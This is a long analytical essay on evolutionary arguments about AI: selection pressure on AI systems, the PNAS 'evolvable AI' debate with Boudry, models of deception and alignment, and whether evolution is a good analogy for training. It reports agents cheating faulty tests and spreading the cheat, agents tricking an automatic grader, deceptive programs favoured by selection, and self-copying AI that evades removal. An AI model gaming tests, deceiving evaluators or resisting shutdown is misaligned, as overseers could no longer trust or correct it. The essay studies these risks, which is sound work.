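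The effect on the research itself may be larger. Cotra (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026) estimates that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) AI capabilities grow partly because of more computing power, so doubling the overall pace requires better algorithms to arrive about two to three times as fast. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments contribute equally to better algorithms, the work has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research is faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra's estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal contributions, which nobody has established.

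The biologists' speed limit assumes that conditions change at a constant rate. Suppose that regulators close a quarter of the gap between what they understand and what AI can do each year, while AI advances by one unit a year. The gap settles at four units, or at eight if AI advances by two units a year. If AI's pace keeps doubling, the gap keeps growing. *METR Time Horizons* found that the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubled about every 3.5 months among models from 2024 and 2025. At that rate, if a law took three years to write, the length would double about ten times in the meantime, roughly a thousandfold increase.

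### Cultural drift

Culture would have to keep up with technological change, but Robin Hanson thinks that selection no longer keeps culture adaptive. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares cultural evolution to driving a car. Just as a driver who goes too fast or reacts too slowly for the bends will leave the road, a culture will become maladaptive if it has too little variety and selection for how fast conditions change and customs drift.

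Hanson argues that those conditions held three hundred years ago. The human population doubled about once every thousand years, and there were hundreds of thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures. War, famine and disease destroyed the cultures that went wrong, and their neighbours took over. Today the world economy doubles in less than 20 years, elites everywhere share much the same culture, and cultures hardly ever die. Selection now acts mainly through differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have an effect.

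Hanson compares shared norms to the features that define a species. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises his starting point as the claim that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. He also thinks people inherit values inaccurately because they have to infer them from examples, and he argues in *Abstraction Worsens Drift* that this noise adds to cultural drift. In the Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he warns against taking comfort from the fact that the world has always changed, because change has never been this fast.

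Hanson's clearest case is low fertility. South Korea has spent heavily for years to encourage births, but its fertility rate fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023, about a third of what a stable population needs. Hanson expects that small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, will eventually replace the dominant culture. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America. If their population kept doubling every 20 years, as he says it has been, it would reach 8 billion in less than 300 years. That assumes their children don't leave and that land and customs allow such growth throughout.

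The rest of the argument is weaker. Hanson suggests that people may be returning to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less war and religion. Many people would consider much of this to be progress. He answers that lineages with maladaptive habits disappear, along with anything else their members hoped to achieve. That is a good reason to care about survival, but it doesn't make every adaptive custom worth keeping. Societies can also correct some mistakes without collapsing. Farmers adopt better crops and doctors adopt vaccines because trials show that they work. Hanson's argument applies best to problems that are slow and hard to measure, or that people don't want to fix.

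Hanson thinks selection has stopped correcting laws and shared norms, but he makes an exception for technology and business, where people can easily try new things and innovation is at a record high. This exception gives little reason to trust selection with dangerous technology, because laws and shared norms do much to determine whether people use a technology safely. The remedies he mentions for strengthening selection, which are more poverty, war and disease, would obviously do severe harm, and he doubts that even these would be enough.

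### Learning faster than selection

If natural selection is too slow, faster ways to adapt might replace it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three of them in a mathematical model. Individuals choose between two actions, one of which succeeds in wet years, say, and the other in dry years. Those who choose wrongly leave no offspring. If the chance of a wet year is $p$, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share $p$ of its members choose the action for wet years, much as desert plants do best by keeping some of their seeds dormant. When the share is $f$ instead, the lineage loses

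$$p\ln\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

of its growth rate in each generation.

In the main example, the chance of a wet year rises permanently from 40 to 60 per cent, and one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new climate. Under Darwinian evolution, everyone's inherited behaviour is fixed, and the population improves only as that rare type spreads. Under Lamarckian evolution, the others also learn and pass on what they learn, closing 10 per cent of the remaining gap between their behaviour and the rare type's in each generation. Under agent-directed evolution, they first create variants of themselves, each of which closes a random share of that gap, up to half. They keep the best variant, then learn as in the Lamarckian case.

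| Form of adaptation | Generations until 90% of the loss is gone | Generations until 99% is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 2.0 | 3.9 |

The difference in speed between selection and learning is smaller than it looks, because selection takes most of the 145 generations to make a rare type common. After that, it takes 20 generations to go from 90 to 99 per cent, compared with 11 for learning. If learning closed less than about 8 per cent of the remaining gap per generation, selection would be faster in the long run. The model also leaves out mutation and assumes that every new variant is an improvement, which real inventors cannot count on.

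Lo and Zhao then drop the assumption that the agents are aiming at the right target. An evaluator, such as a benchmark, now rewards different behaviour from what the environment rewards. The agents approach the wrong target as fast as they would have approached the right one, and making more variants gets them there sooner. Their scores keep improving, but part of the real loss never goes away.

Natural selection can still correct the mistake in this model, because it acts on who leaves offspring, whatever the evaluator's scores. But the correction is slow. Suppose the evaluator rewards a share of 50 per cent when the best share is 60. The agents get close to 50 per cent within about six generations, while the rare type that behaves correctly takes about 450 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population. If a single update had moved every individual to the wrong target,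 including the rare type, no better type would have been left for selection to favour.

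## Whether AI systems will evolve, and towards what

The agents in that model are imaginary, but people also dispute whether selection shapes real AI systems and which traits it would favour in them. The dispute took its present form in 2023, when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will tend to make AI systems selfish. Everyone involved accepts the same theory of evolution, but their forecasts range from obedient machines to the replacement of humanity.

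### Competition and selfishness

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They differ from one another, new ones resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs, and some spread much further than others. Selection therefore acts on AI, and Hendrycks expects it to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, male lions that kill a rival's cubs leave more offspring because the mothers are soon ready to mate again, even though the lions don't intend to spread their genes.

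Hendrycks argues that companies and armies do most of the selecting. An AI agent that breaks the law when it can avoid getting caught has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will usually earn more. He also expects owners to eventually drop an agent that is easy to switch off and keep one they rely on for everything, although nobody wanted an agent that is hard to remove. Kinship and repeated dealings restrain selfishness in nature, but he thinks they will do little to restrain machines that outperform people at everything.

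The example of the agent that is hard to remove requires only that customers keep whatever would be inconvenient to replace, even if the AI has no hidden motives and doesn't copy itself.

### AI as a domesticated species

In their 2025 philosophy paper *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders choose which dogs reproduce. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because owners often kill or refuse to breed dogs that attack people. They argue that Hendrycks shows that AI undergoes selection in Lewontin's broad sense, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

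Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* treats "Darwinian" as a matter of degree. It compares evolving populations along several dimensions, including how accurately their members copy themselves, how far success depends on the members' own characteristics rather than luck, and whether small changes in design cause small changes in fitness. Bacteria that evolve resistance to a drug are close to the Darwinian extreme. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they multiply at different rates but don't mutate.

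AI development also looks like a marginal case of evolution. Engineers often make large changes at once, and they borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes the lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to another dimension, the amount of intelligent direction. Developers foresee some effects of a change before making it and decide which results to keep. But a low score on these dimensions shows only that AI development differs from biological evolution, and even a process very unlike evolution can turn out badly.

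Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated as long as people decide which ones to train, release and retire. Developers also try to weed out signs of deceit or power-seeking, so such traits should normally make a system less likely to have successors. Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

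One objection is that an intelligent system might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. For selection to produce that selfishness, AI systems would have to become slightly more selfish with each generation without developers ever noticing and pushing back. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this.

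Darwin described a kind of selection between natural selection and deliberate breeding, which he called unconscious, in which owners keep the animals they like best and change the breed without planning to. Businesses could change AI in the same way by keeping the systems they find hardest to replace. Hendrycks's hard-to-remove agent may be an example. At each step the business would get a convenient product and see nothing to correct.

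Boudry and Friederich consider whether markets might accidentally select for dangerous traits. Comparing AI with aviation and nuclear energy, they argue that even ruthless competition need not favour selfish machines. Airlines compete hard and flying has become very safe, but plane crashes are widely reported. In the simulated token market of Pilgrim and colleagues, where wrong answers carried no penalty, competition made the agents less accurate.

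The two philosophers do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money, they would "go feral", like farm animals that escape and breed in the wild. Blind selection could then favour the systems best at surviving and at resisting attempts to switch them off.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. In the ecosystem scenario, according to the abstract, selfish replication reliably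 produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

Their evidence includes Tierra, a program from the early 1990s in which small pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Some soon evolved into parasites that used their neighbours' copying instructions, though none of the code was intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without having a mind. The summary concludes that evolving AI could be dangerous long before it matches human intelligence, because an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later take resources that people need to live.

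Boudry wrote a long answer and condensed it into a commentary, which PNAS published in July with a short response from the three authors. Both sides distinguish supervised from unsupervised copying, so they disagree mainly about how stable supervised copying is and how soon unsupervised copying may arise.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that farm animals are a misleading comparison for AI because breeders selected for traits such as fur colour and milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animal. AI developers select for intelligence, the trait that gives people control over other species. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. The example shows that ability doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, while a better coding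 agent is also better at finding ways around restrictions, whatever leads it to try.

The three authors also said that nobody is in charge of the breeding. Anyone can download an open-weights model (one whose parameters its developer has published), modify it and pass it on. Some users will select for engagement, some for evading filters, and criminals for success in attacks. Boudry replies that selection by many different people is still breeding. Medieval farmers developed crops without a central plan, and dog breeders with different tastes produced very different dogs, so a variety of selectors should make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish. This is a good point about traits that only some users want, but it doesn't apply to a trait that helps a system spread under nearly all selectors, such as being hard to uninstall.

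Boudry compares AI that people have bred for harmful purposes to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He blames the damage on human greed, not blind evolution. He may be right about the blame, but smoking killed roughly 100 million people in the twentieth century, so selection can do enormous harm even when humans control it.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) stress in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI can test only its behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in a million uses. Ten thousand tests would have only a 1 per cent chance of revealing the fault, and a billion uses would produce about 1,000 disasters. Boudry accepts that developers don't fully understand what they are selecting, but points out that dog breeders knew nothing about genes either. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because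 a fault that a dog breeder overlooks affects only a few dogs, while a fault in an AI model is present in every copy.

Boudry holds that language models only appear to deceive, because they continue the kind of stories people write. A moth whose wings imitate a leaf deceives birds in the biological sense, since its genes spread when the trick works. He argues that a deployed language model gains no such advantage from deception, and that when developers discover deceptive behaviour, they train it out of the next version. Müller and colleagues respond that the origin of deception makes little difference to its effects. Deception gives an AI system leverage over people, which might help it gain the ability to copy itself with variation, and that would make an ecosystem scenario possible.

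Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, though not as a result of evolution. In their original paper, they also pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly rewrites coding agents, tests them and stores the useful versions as parents for new ones. Boudry notes that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have descendants, and he is right that this is breeding. It could stop being breeding only if the agents could keep running and copying themselves regardless of their scores.

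The paper had warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals over a very long time, whereas AI has been domesticated from the start. The three authors replied that their point was that scientists already knew the routes by which new diseases reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have narrowed them. They also invoked the precautionary principle, saying that people should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry pointed out that caution can also cause deaths. In 2021 several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine because of rare blood clots, although by his account the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. He allowed that catastrophic and irreversible risks may need a stricter rule.

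### Trying to remove AI that copies itself

Both sides expect self-copying AI to be hard to eradicate. Imperfect control selects for copies that escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one copy in a million can hide from a security tool, and each use of the tool deletes 99 per cent of the others. The ratio of hidden copies to ordinary ones grows a hundredfold each time, so after three uses half of the remaining copies can hide. If there are only 1,000 copies to begin with, probably none can hide, and two or three uses in quick succession may delete them all.

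Boudry still doesn't expect a catastrophe. He thinks computer viruses are the closest precedent, and defenders have kept up with them for decades. But the precedent is imperfect because most computer viruses don't evolve. Some alter their own code, but human programmers write the new versions of the rest. Digital copying is also so accurate that a self-copying AI might hardly vary by accident. It would need another source of variation, most obviously the AI itself. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model might work out which functions it needs to survive, then find the code for them and add it, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

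The origins of AI systems might slow their evolution. A reader of Boudry's essay remarked that feral dogs aren't wolves. They descend from pets and working animals, and they are still more likely to lick a person than to bite. AI systems that escaped might likewise keep much of their trained behavior for a while. But dogs change slowly, and a system that can rewrite itself might change faster.

### AI systems that design their successors

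Boudry and Friederich point out that AI systems might also plan their own development, in which case selection would not be blind even without people. Harris models an intermediate case, in which AI systems design their successors while people decide how much computing power each one receives. He places all possible programs on a tree that branches forever. Program $m$ designs successor $n$ with probability $Q_{nm}$, which people can't control because it depends on how the program works. They control only its fitness $f_m$, the computing power that they give to its descendants. If $y_m(t)$ is the abundance of program $m$ in generation $t$, then

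$$y_n(t+1)=\sum_m Q_{nm}\,f_m\,y_m(t).$$

Genetic mutations are mostly small and roughly reversible, so a biological population can settle near a peak of fitness. On Harris's tree, there is no way back to an earlier program, and a successor may have little in common with its parent, so fitness need not rise. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness falls forever, and people cannot stop this by reallocating computing power because they have no better program to choose.

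A program's long-run success depends on how fast its whole line of descendants grows, which Harris measures with the "lineage exponent". Suppose that program A has three successors and each of its descendants has one, while program B has one successor and each of its descendants has two. In the first generation A has three descendants and B has one, but in the third A still has three and B has four.

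Harris proves that fitness rises to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance $\eta$ of producing a "locked" copy, which keeps reproducing itself unchanged. After $t$ generations, a program of fitness $f$ then has at least $\eta f^t$ locked descendants. A small $\eta$ only delays the result. If $\eta$ is 1 per cent, a line of fitness 2 overtakes a line of fitness 1.5 that started out equally common after about 16 generations. Locked copies restore the heredity that selection needs to preserve fitter programs.

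However, the highest fitness is best only by whatever standard people use to allocate computing power. Harris shows that if usefulness to people only correlates with fitness, and a program can do unlimited harm, the outcome can be catastrophic even as fitness approaches its maximum. For example, if the share of unfit programs in the population halves each generation but the damage each one does triples, total damage grows by half every generation.

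His result about deception is directly relevant to the PNAS exchange. If a program's fitness is the sum of its real ability and its success in fooling its evaluators, selection favours both. When ability contributes 10 and deception adds 3, a deceptive type that starts as one program in a million outnumbers equally capable honest programs after about 53 generations. It would still come to outnumber them, but more slowly, if deception reduced its own ability from 10 to 8.

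The calculation doesn't require AI systems to start out selfish or to want to survive, so it avoids the circularity that Boudry and Friederich criticized. It also weakens Boudry's claim that language models have no stake in deceiving anyone. A single deployed model may have none, but if developers build the next model from the one that seemed best in tests, the ability to seem good can spread. Whether deception increases fitness depends on how often developers catch it and how they respond, which the calculation doesn't specify.

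Harris suggests that objective tests would be safer than human judgement for deciding which programs reproduce. This works only if the tests are sound, since a program can also exploit a badly written test. He acknowledges that his programs don't communicate with one another or adapt to what people do.

### Whether AI will need people

The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, examine when this would be true. In their model, an aligned AI instance uses some of its resources to serve people, while a self-directed instance uses everything to copy itself. If the service makes humanity richer in general, competing AI lineages benefit equally, so selection doesn't favour the lineages that provided it.

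Alignment can still spread if it helps a lineage of AI systems recover from failures. All the instances of a lineage share parameters and infrastructure, so one failure can disable them all at once. If people then restore mainly the instances that served them, a lineage with some aligned members is more likely to recover.

Suppose that an aligned instance normally leaves 1.5 copies and a self-directed one leaves 2, and that one generation in ten brings a failure. People restore every aligned instance. A share $e$ of the self-directed ones also recover, because people restore them by mistake or because they can restore themselves. In the long run, selection favours the share $f$ of aligned instances that maximises

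$$0.9\ln(2-0.5f)+0.1\ln\bigl(f+(1-f)e\bigr).$$

| Self-directed instances that recover | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 17.5% |
| 31% or more | None |

A mixture does best, as it does for desert plants that keep some of their seeds dormant. The table also illustrates Lo and Zhao's two conditions: people must direct their help accurately towards aligned systems, and AI must keep needing that help.

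Both conditions can weaken. AI lineages may devote resources to restoring themselves, or become so numerous that people can restore only a few of them. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and those who don't check benefit too. Lo and Zhao attribute this last change to natural selection among humans, which would be far too slow to matter for AI. But a company could drop an expensive evaluation within months if its competitors benefit from it without paying.

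Even where selection favours some alignment, it may not favour enough for people to survive. In the model, aligned activity helps the human population grow and self-directed activity shrinks it. A smaller population can restore fewer systems, which further weakens the incentive for alignment. If AI can't recover without people, their decline also makes AI less abundant and so less harmful, and under Lo and Zhao's assumptions AI can't drive humanity extinct. People lose this protection if AI can grow on its own.

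Punishing self-directed systems helps only if the penalty is neither too small nor too large. Suppose self-direction gains a lineage 3 units, a perfect disguise loses it 5, and evaluators catch every open offender but also punish a tenth of the aligned systems by mistake. Serving people is then the best strategy only if the penalty is between about 3.3 and 20 units. A smaller penalty makes open self-direction the best strategy, and a larger one favors disguised self-direction. Lo and Zhao also find that alignment which depends on such restrictions fades once people lift them, unless people keep rewarding it in some other way.

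### Cheating that spreads by imitation

All these models assume that behaviour spreads because the systems that have it leave more copies, but it can also spread among agents that neither reproduce nor die. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. It could instead act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault.

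Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In the first round, before agents could see each other's work, 33 per cent of those in teams of 4 or 16 cheated. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the teams' instructions, which stated that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated, so teamwork itself did not cause the first-round cheating.

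After the first round, the agents could open a file that listed their teammates' code and marked each entry as accepted or rejected. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Marking the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this, and agents continued to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

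Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a similar spread at Google DeepMind. A group of AI agents had solved 37 of 71 mathematical problems when one of them found a way to trick the automatic grader. The trick spread through the group's shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34. About 9 per cent of the agents exploited the flaw readily, and another 5 per cent joined in after hesitating. The false solutions went through even though more agents, 24 per cent, refused and tried to raise the alarm.

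The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents picked up exploits from a message board. Incidents like this can make imitation look more powerful than it is. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so what they read there may have changed them less than it seems. Vaid's experiments reduce this doubt considerably, because the agents that copied the cheat came from a group whose members rarely cheated when alone.

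In the Price equation, if no agent leaves more copies than another, the selection term is zero and all the change comes from the second term. People completely controlled the copying of these agents, so the agents were fully domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition, but cheating still spread. This change is easier to undo than an evolved one, since deleting the shared record removes the bad example. It could last longer if agents kept their memories, or if developers trained new models on the record.

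### Predictions that could settle the dispute

If nobody chooses which AI systems get copied, evolutionary theory gives a fairly firm prediction that the systems that copy themselves best will become common, and that their effects on people will matter only if those effects change how much the systems get copied. Hendrycks, the two philosophers and the PNAS paper all accept this. As long as people choose which systems get copied, the theory predicts much less, because the outcome depends on what people reward and what they can detect.

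The two sides do expect different things from AI that people still control, and developers could look for the differences:

| Observation | If domestication works | If selection favours what escapes notice |
|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour in tests | Declines from one version to the next | Also declines |
| Bad behaviour where nobody tests | Declines as well | Persists or increases |
| Systems that are hard to remove | Customers avoid them | They gain market share |

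Boudry cites a finding that newer models score better on alignment tests, and takes it as a sign that domestication is working. But both sides would predict this result, so it doesn't favour either. Evidence from ordinary use, or from tests the models can't recognise as tests, would be much stronger.

The change from a breeder scenario to an ecosystem scenario might also be gradual. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties: whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist, whether it can alter them, whether something rewards some versions over others, and whether it has access to the outside world. Vaid's agents couldn't copy themselves, but they arguably had three of the five properties, since they wrote new code, stored it in a lasting record and saw which entries had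 been accepted.

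## Whether evolution is a good model for training AI

People also compare evolution with the training of a single AI system. In this analogy, natural selection stands for the training process and humans stand for the trained model, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether AI systems copy themselves or compete. The question is whether a process that selects strongly for one thing produces a mind that wants that thing.

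Developers train a neural network by gradient descent. The network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program gives the network a batch of examples and measures how far its outputs fall short. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have improved the outputs, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to match. As with evolution, nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand.

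### Contraception as a warning

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Yudkowsky, who co-founded it, rely on this analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, begins with squirrels, which hoard nuts because they have an urge to, not because they foresee the winter. Squirrels had to survive winters long before any of them could have understood one, so selection spread an urge that happened to work. Such urges can misfire. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but they ignore visible leaks that people have silenced.

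Human desires have a similar origin. People evolved a taste for sugar rather than a sense of nutrition, and a desire for sex rather than a desire to spread their genes. These desires were good proxies because satisfying them usually led to reproduction. Then people became clever enough to invent sweets and contraceptives, which satisfy the desires without the reproductive benefit. Similarly, Soares and Yudkowsky expect training to instil in an AI whatever drives most easily produce good behaviour at the time. They expect a more capable AI to then find ways to satisfy those drives that its makers never intended. Soares has used the term "sharp left turn" for the dangerous moment when a system's abilities suddenly extend to new fields but its good behaviour doesn't.

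In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares distinguishes two claims, the more modest of which is that people don't maximise their genetic fitness. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that was better at finding safe places with plenty of food. Soares wouldn't accept, and few others would.

His stronger claim is that the future would not be good if an AI valued goodness only the way people value fitness. He argues that a small mismatch grows as an agent gains options. Most parents love their children, which seems close to what selection favoured. But in *A lot of people want kids*, Soares and Yudkowsky imagine a safe treatment that protects children from all illness by replacing the DNA in their cells with different molecular machinery. They expect that nearly all parents would eventually choose it, so families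 would survive without human genes. An AI that cared about friendliness in the same way might create something that resembled friendliness but was worthless to people.

The modest claim is true, but the human case only partly supports the stronger one. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrases the premise of Soares and Yudkowsky's book as the claim that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind reveals little about what it will want in other conditions. That is a reason to be uncertain about an AI's goals, not to expect the worst. Soares and Yudkowsky also assume that a powerful AI with strange goals would wipe out humanity as a side effect, which needs separate support.

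### Cannell's case for success

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, draws the opposite lesson from human evolution. He argues that if selection is for copies of genes, people should judge the result by counting the copies. There are about 8 billion humans and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, and Cannell puts humanity's score at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. He thinks that Soares criticises one detail of the design and overlooks how well it worked, and that an AI that advanced human goals to the same degree would exceed anyone's hopes.

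Cannell also says that if intelligence usually made species stop reproducing, people would find the ruins of civilisations built by dinosaurs or elephants that became intelligent and then died out. Nobody has found any. He adds that some people, such as nobles obsessed with their bloodlines, deliberately try to have descendants. If the less direct drives began to fail, genes that encourage this behaviour would spread.

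Critics object that Cannell judges evolution's success by total numbers, whereas selection favours genes that become more common relative to others. In models of evolutionary suicide, such genes can spread even as the population collapses. Cannell answered that the exact measure doesn't matter, because humans have done well by any reasonable one. Another commenter added that by the critics' measure, a gene would be a perfect success if it spread to everyone while cutting the population from a million to ten. Selection can favour such a gene even though this outcome would be an absurd goal, which is a reason to doubt that evolution has a goal at all.

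TekhneMakre, a pseudonymous forum writer, concluded while debating Cannell in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) that the pessimistic argument holds even if evolution has no goal. A process can select very strongly for X and still produce an agent that plans for Y, because X and Y occurred together where the selection took place.

Denying that evolution has a single goal can also support optimism. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* concludes that AIs should be much more likely to do what training selected them for. If selection favoured particular traits, such as thick fur or a desire for sex, animals turned out as selected. But this is good news only if developers select for the right traits. For example, if they reward answers that people like, they may get a system that tries to be liked.

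Cannell's evidence also comes from one species at one moment. Humans are the only species known to have built a technological civilisation, so the lack of other ruins suggests that few species got that far, rather than that many did and survived. One species' survival is weak evidence, because it is only twice as likely if all such species survive as if half do. Cannell notes that if humans had failed, nobody would be here to observe it.

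Success so far doesn't show what will happen next either. TekhneMakre argues that people developed technology for their own purposes, and that the extra copies of human DNA are a temporary by-product of the power technology gave them. Similarly, an AI with goals of its own might serve people well as long as that helped it gain power. Cannell answers that calling the success temporary assumes the catastrophe the analogy is supposed to predict. But people's present choices and intentions are also evidence that the success may be temporary. Women worldwide now have fewer than half as many children on average as they did in the 1960s, and some people openly hope that humanity will one day stop depending on DNA.

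Some of Cannell's defenders reply that groups with large families will replace the rest, which would end the evolutionary disequilibrium that Bostrom describes. This correction would take many generations, and it would work only if people don't escape genetic selection first. Developers can correct an AI much faster, but only while they can still retrain it.

Cannell concedes that his analogy fails if a single AI takes over the world. A population can succeed even if most of its members don't, and he expects many AI systems to balance one another's faults. He compares a takeover by one AI to a medieval person taking over the world by magic, and gives only a 50 to 90 per cent chance that a world ruled by that person would still score well on genetic fitness. Balancing also requires the systems to have different faults, but all copies of one model share the same faults.

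### Pope's objection to both sides

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the human case provides almost no evidence about AI. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) starts from the fact that humans are the product of two very different processes, natural selection and learning. Selection changes genomes, and a genome builds a brain with certain learning rules and certain sources of pleasure and pain. The genome doesn't contain a person's knowledge or opinions, which the brain learns from experience.

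Learning is much faster than selection. If a brain makes two adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while selection makes one adjustment per generation. For most of the history of life, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Then humans began to pass on knowledge through culture. Pope estimates that even if only a ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. He thinks this change explains the sudden growth in human abilities. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep what it learns, so they can't get a comparable jump by starting to preserve learning.

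Pope also denies that contraception shows what happens when a trained system enters a new environment. People today acquired their desires as their brains learned from modern experiences, not on the ancient savannah, so Pope describes ancient and modern humans as different "training runs". Unsurprisingly, the same kind of brain behaves differently when trained on different data. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and says that other carmakers can learn almost nothing from it.

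That comparison goes too far, because some of what selection shaped did move into a new environment. The genes that make sugar taste good spread when sweet food was scarce, and they still influence what people buy in supermarkets. Pope is right that learning comes between genes and behaviour, but the proxies Soares and Yudkowsky describe are partly genetic.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, tests Pope's claim by imagining a history in which human abilities grew slowly and smoothly over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He argues that seeing this would make anyone more hopeful about AI, so the actual history should make people less hopeful. Pope replies that the imagined history is nearly impossible and that the real one was to be expected whether or not AI will behave the same way.

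This part of the dispute comes down to one probability. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that general features of optimisation cause sharp left turns, and let $H$ be the fact that humans went through one. For someone who starts with even odds on $G$,

$$P(G\mid H)=\frac{P(H\mid G)}{P(H\mid G)+P(H\mid \text{not }G)}.$$

Suppose that $H$ was 95 per cent likely if $G$ is true. Pope thinks the two-level structure of evolution and learning made $H$ almost certain even if $G$ is false. If $H$ was 90 per cent likely without $G$, observing $H$ raises the probability of $G$ only from 50 to 51 per cent. If it was 30 per cent likely, the probability rises to 76 per cent. Pope's explanation of the human case is good enough to make 90 per cent more plausible than 30 per cent, so the human case is probably only weak evidence for $G$.

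Mowshowitz also argues that AIs may develop something like culture, by doing AI research or by producing training data for their successors. Pope thinks the research would have little similarity to human culture and the training data a moderate similarity. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, largely because of AI's help. That is a large change, but far less than Pope's factor of 100,000 for human culture.

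Mowshowitz is not reassured by the idea that a mind's goals depend on the details of its training, because developers change those details with every new model. Pope answers that developers control those details.

### Choosing what to compare

Soares and Yudkowsky accept that training differs from evolution. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they even advise caution with biological analogies in general. Two other comparisons are common, with animal breeding and with learning in a human brain:

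| | Natural selection | Dog breeding | Learning in a brain | Training an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which shape how brains learn | Genes | Connections between brain cells | The model's parameters |
| How feedback arrives | Some individuals leave more offspring | Breeders choose the parents | Pleasure, pain and surprise | A program turns errors or rewards into a change for each parameter |
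| How often | Once a generation | Once a generation | About twice a second, in Pope's rough estimate | After every batch of examples |
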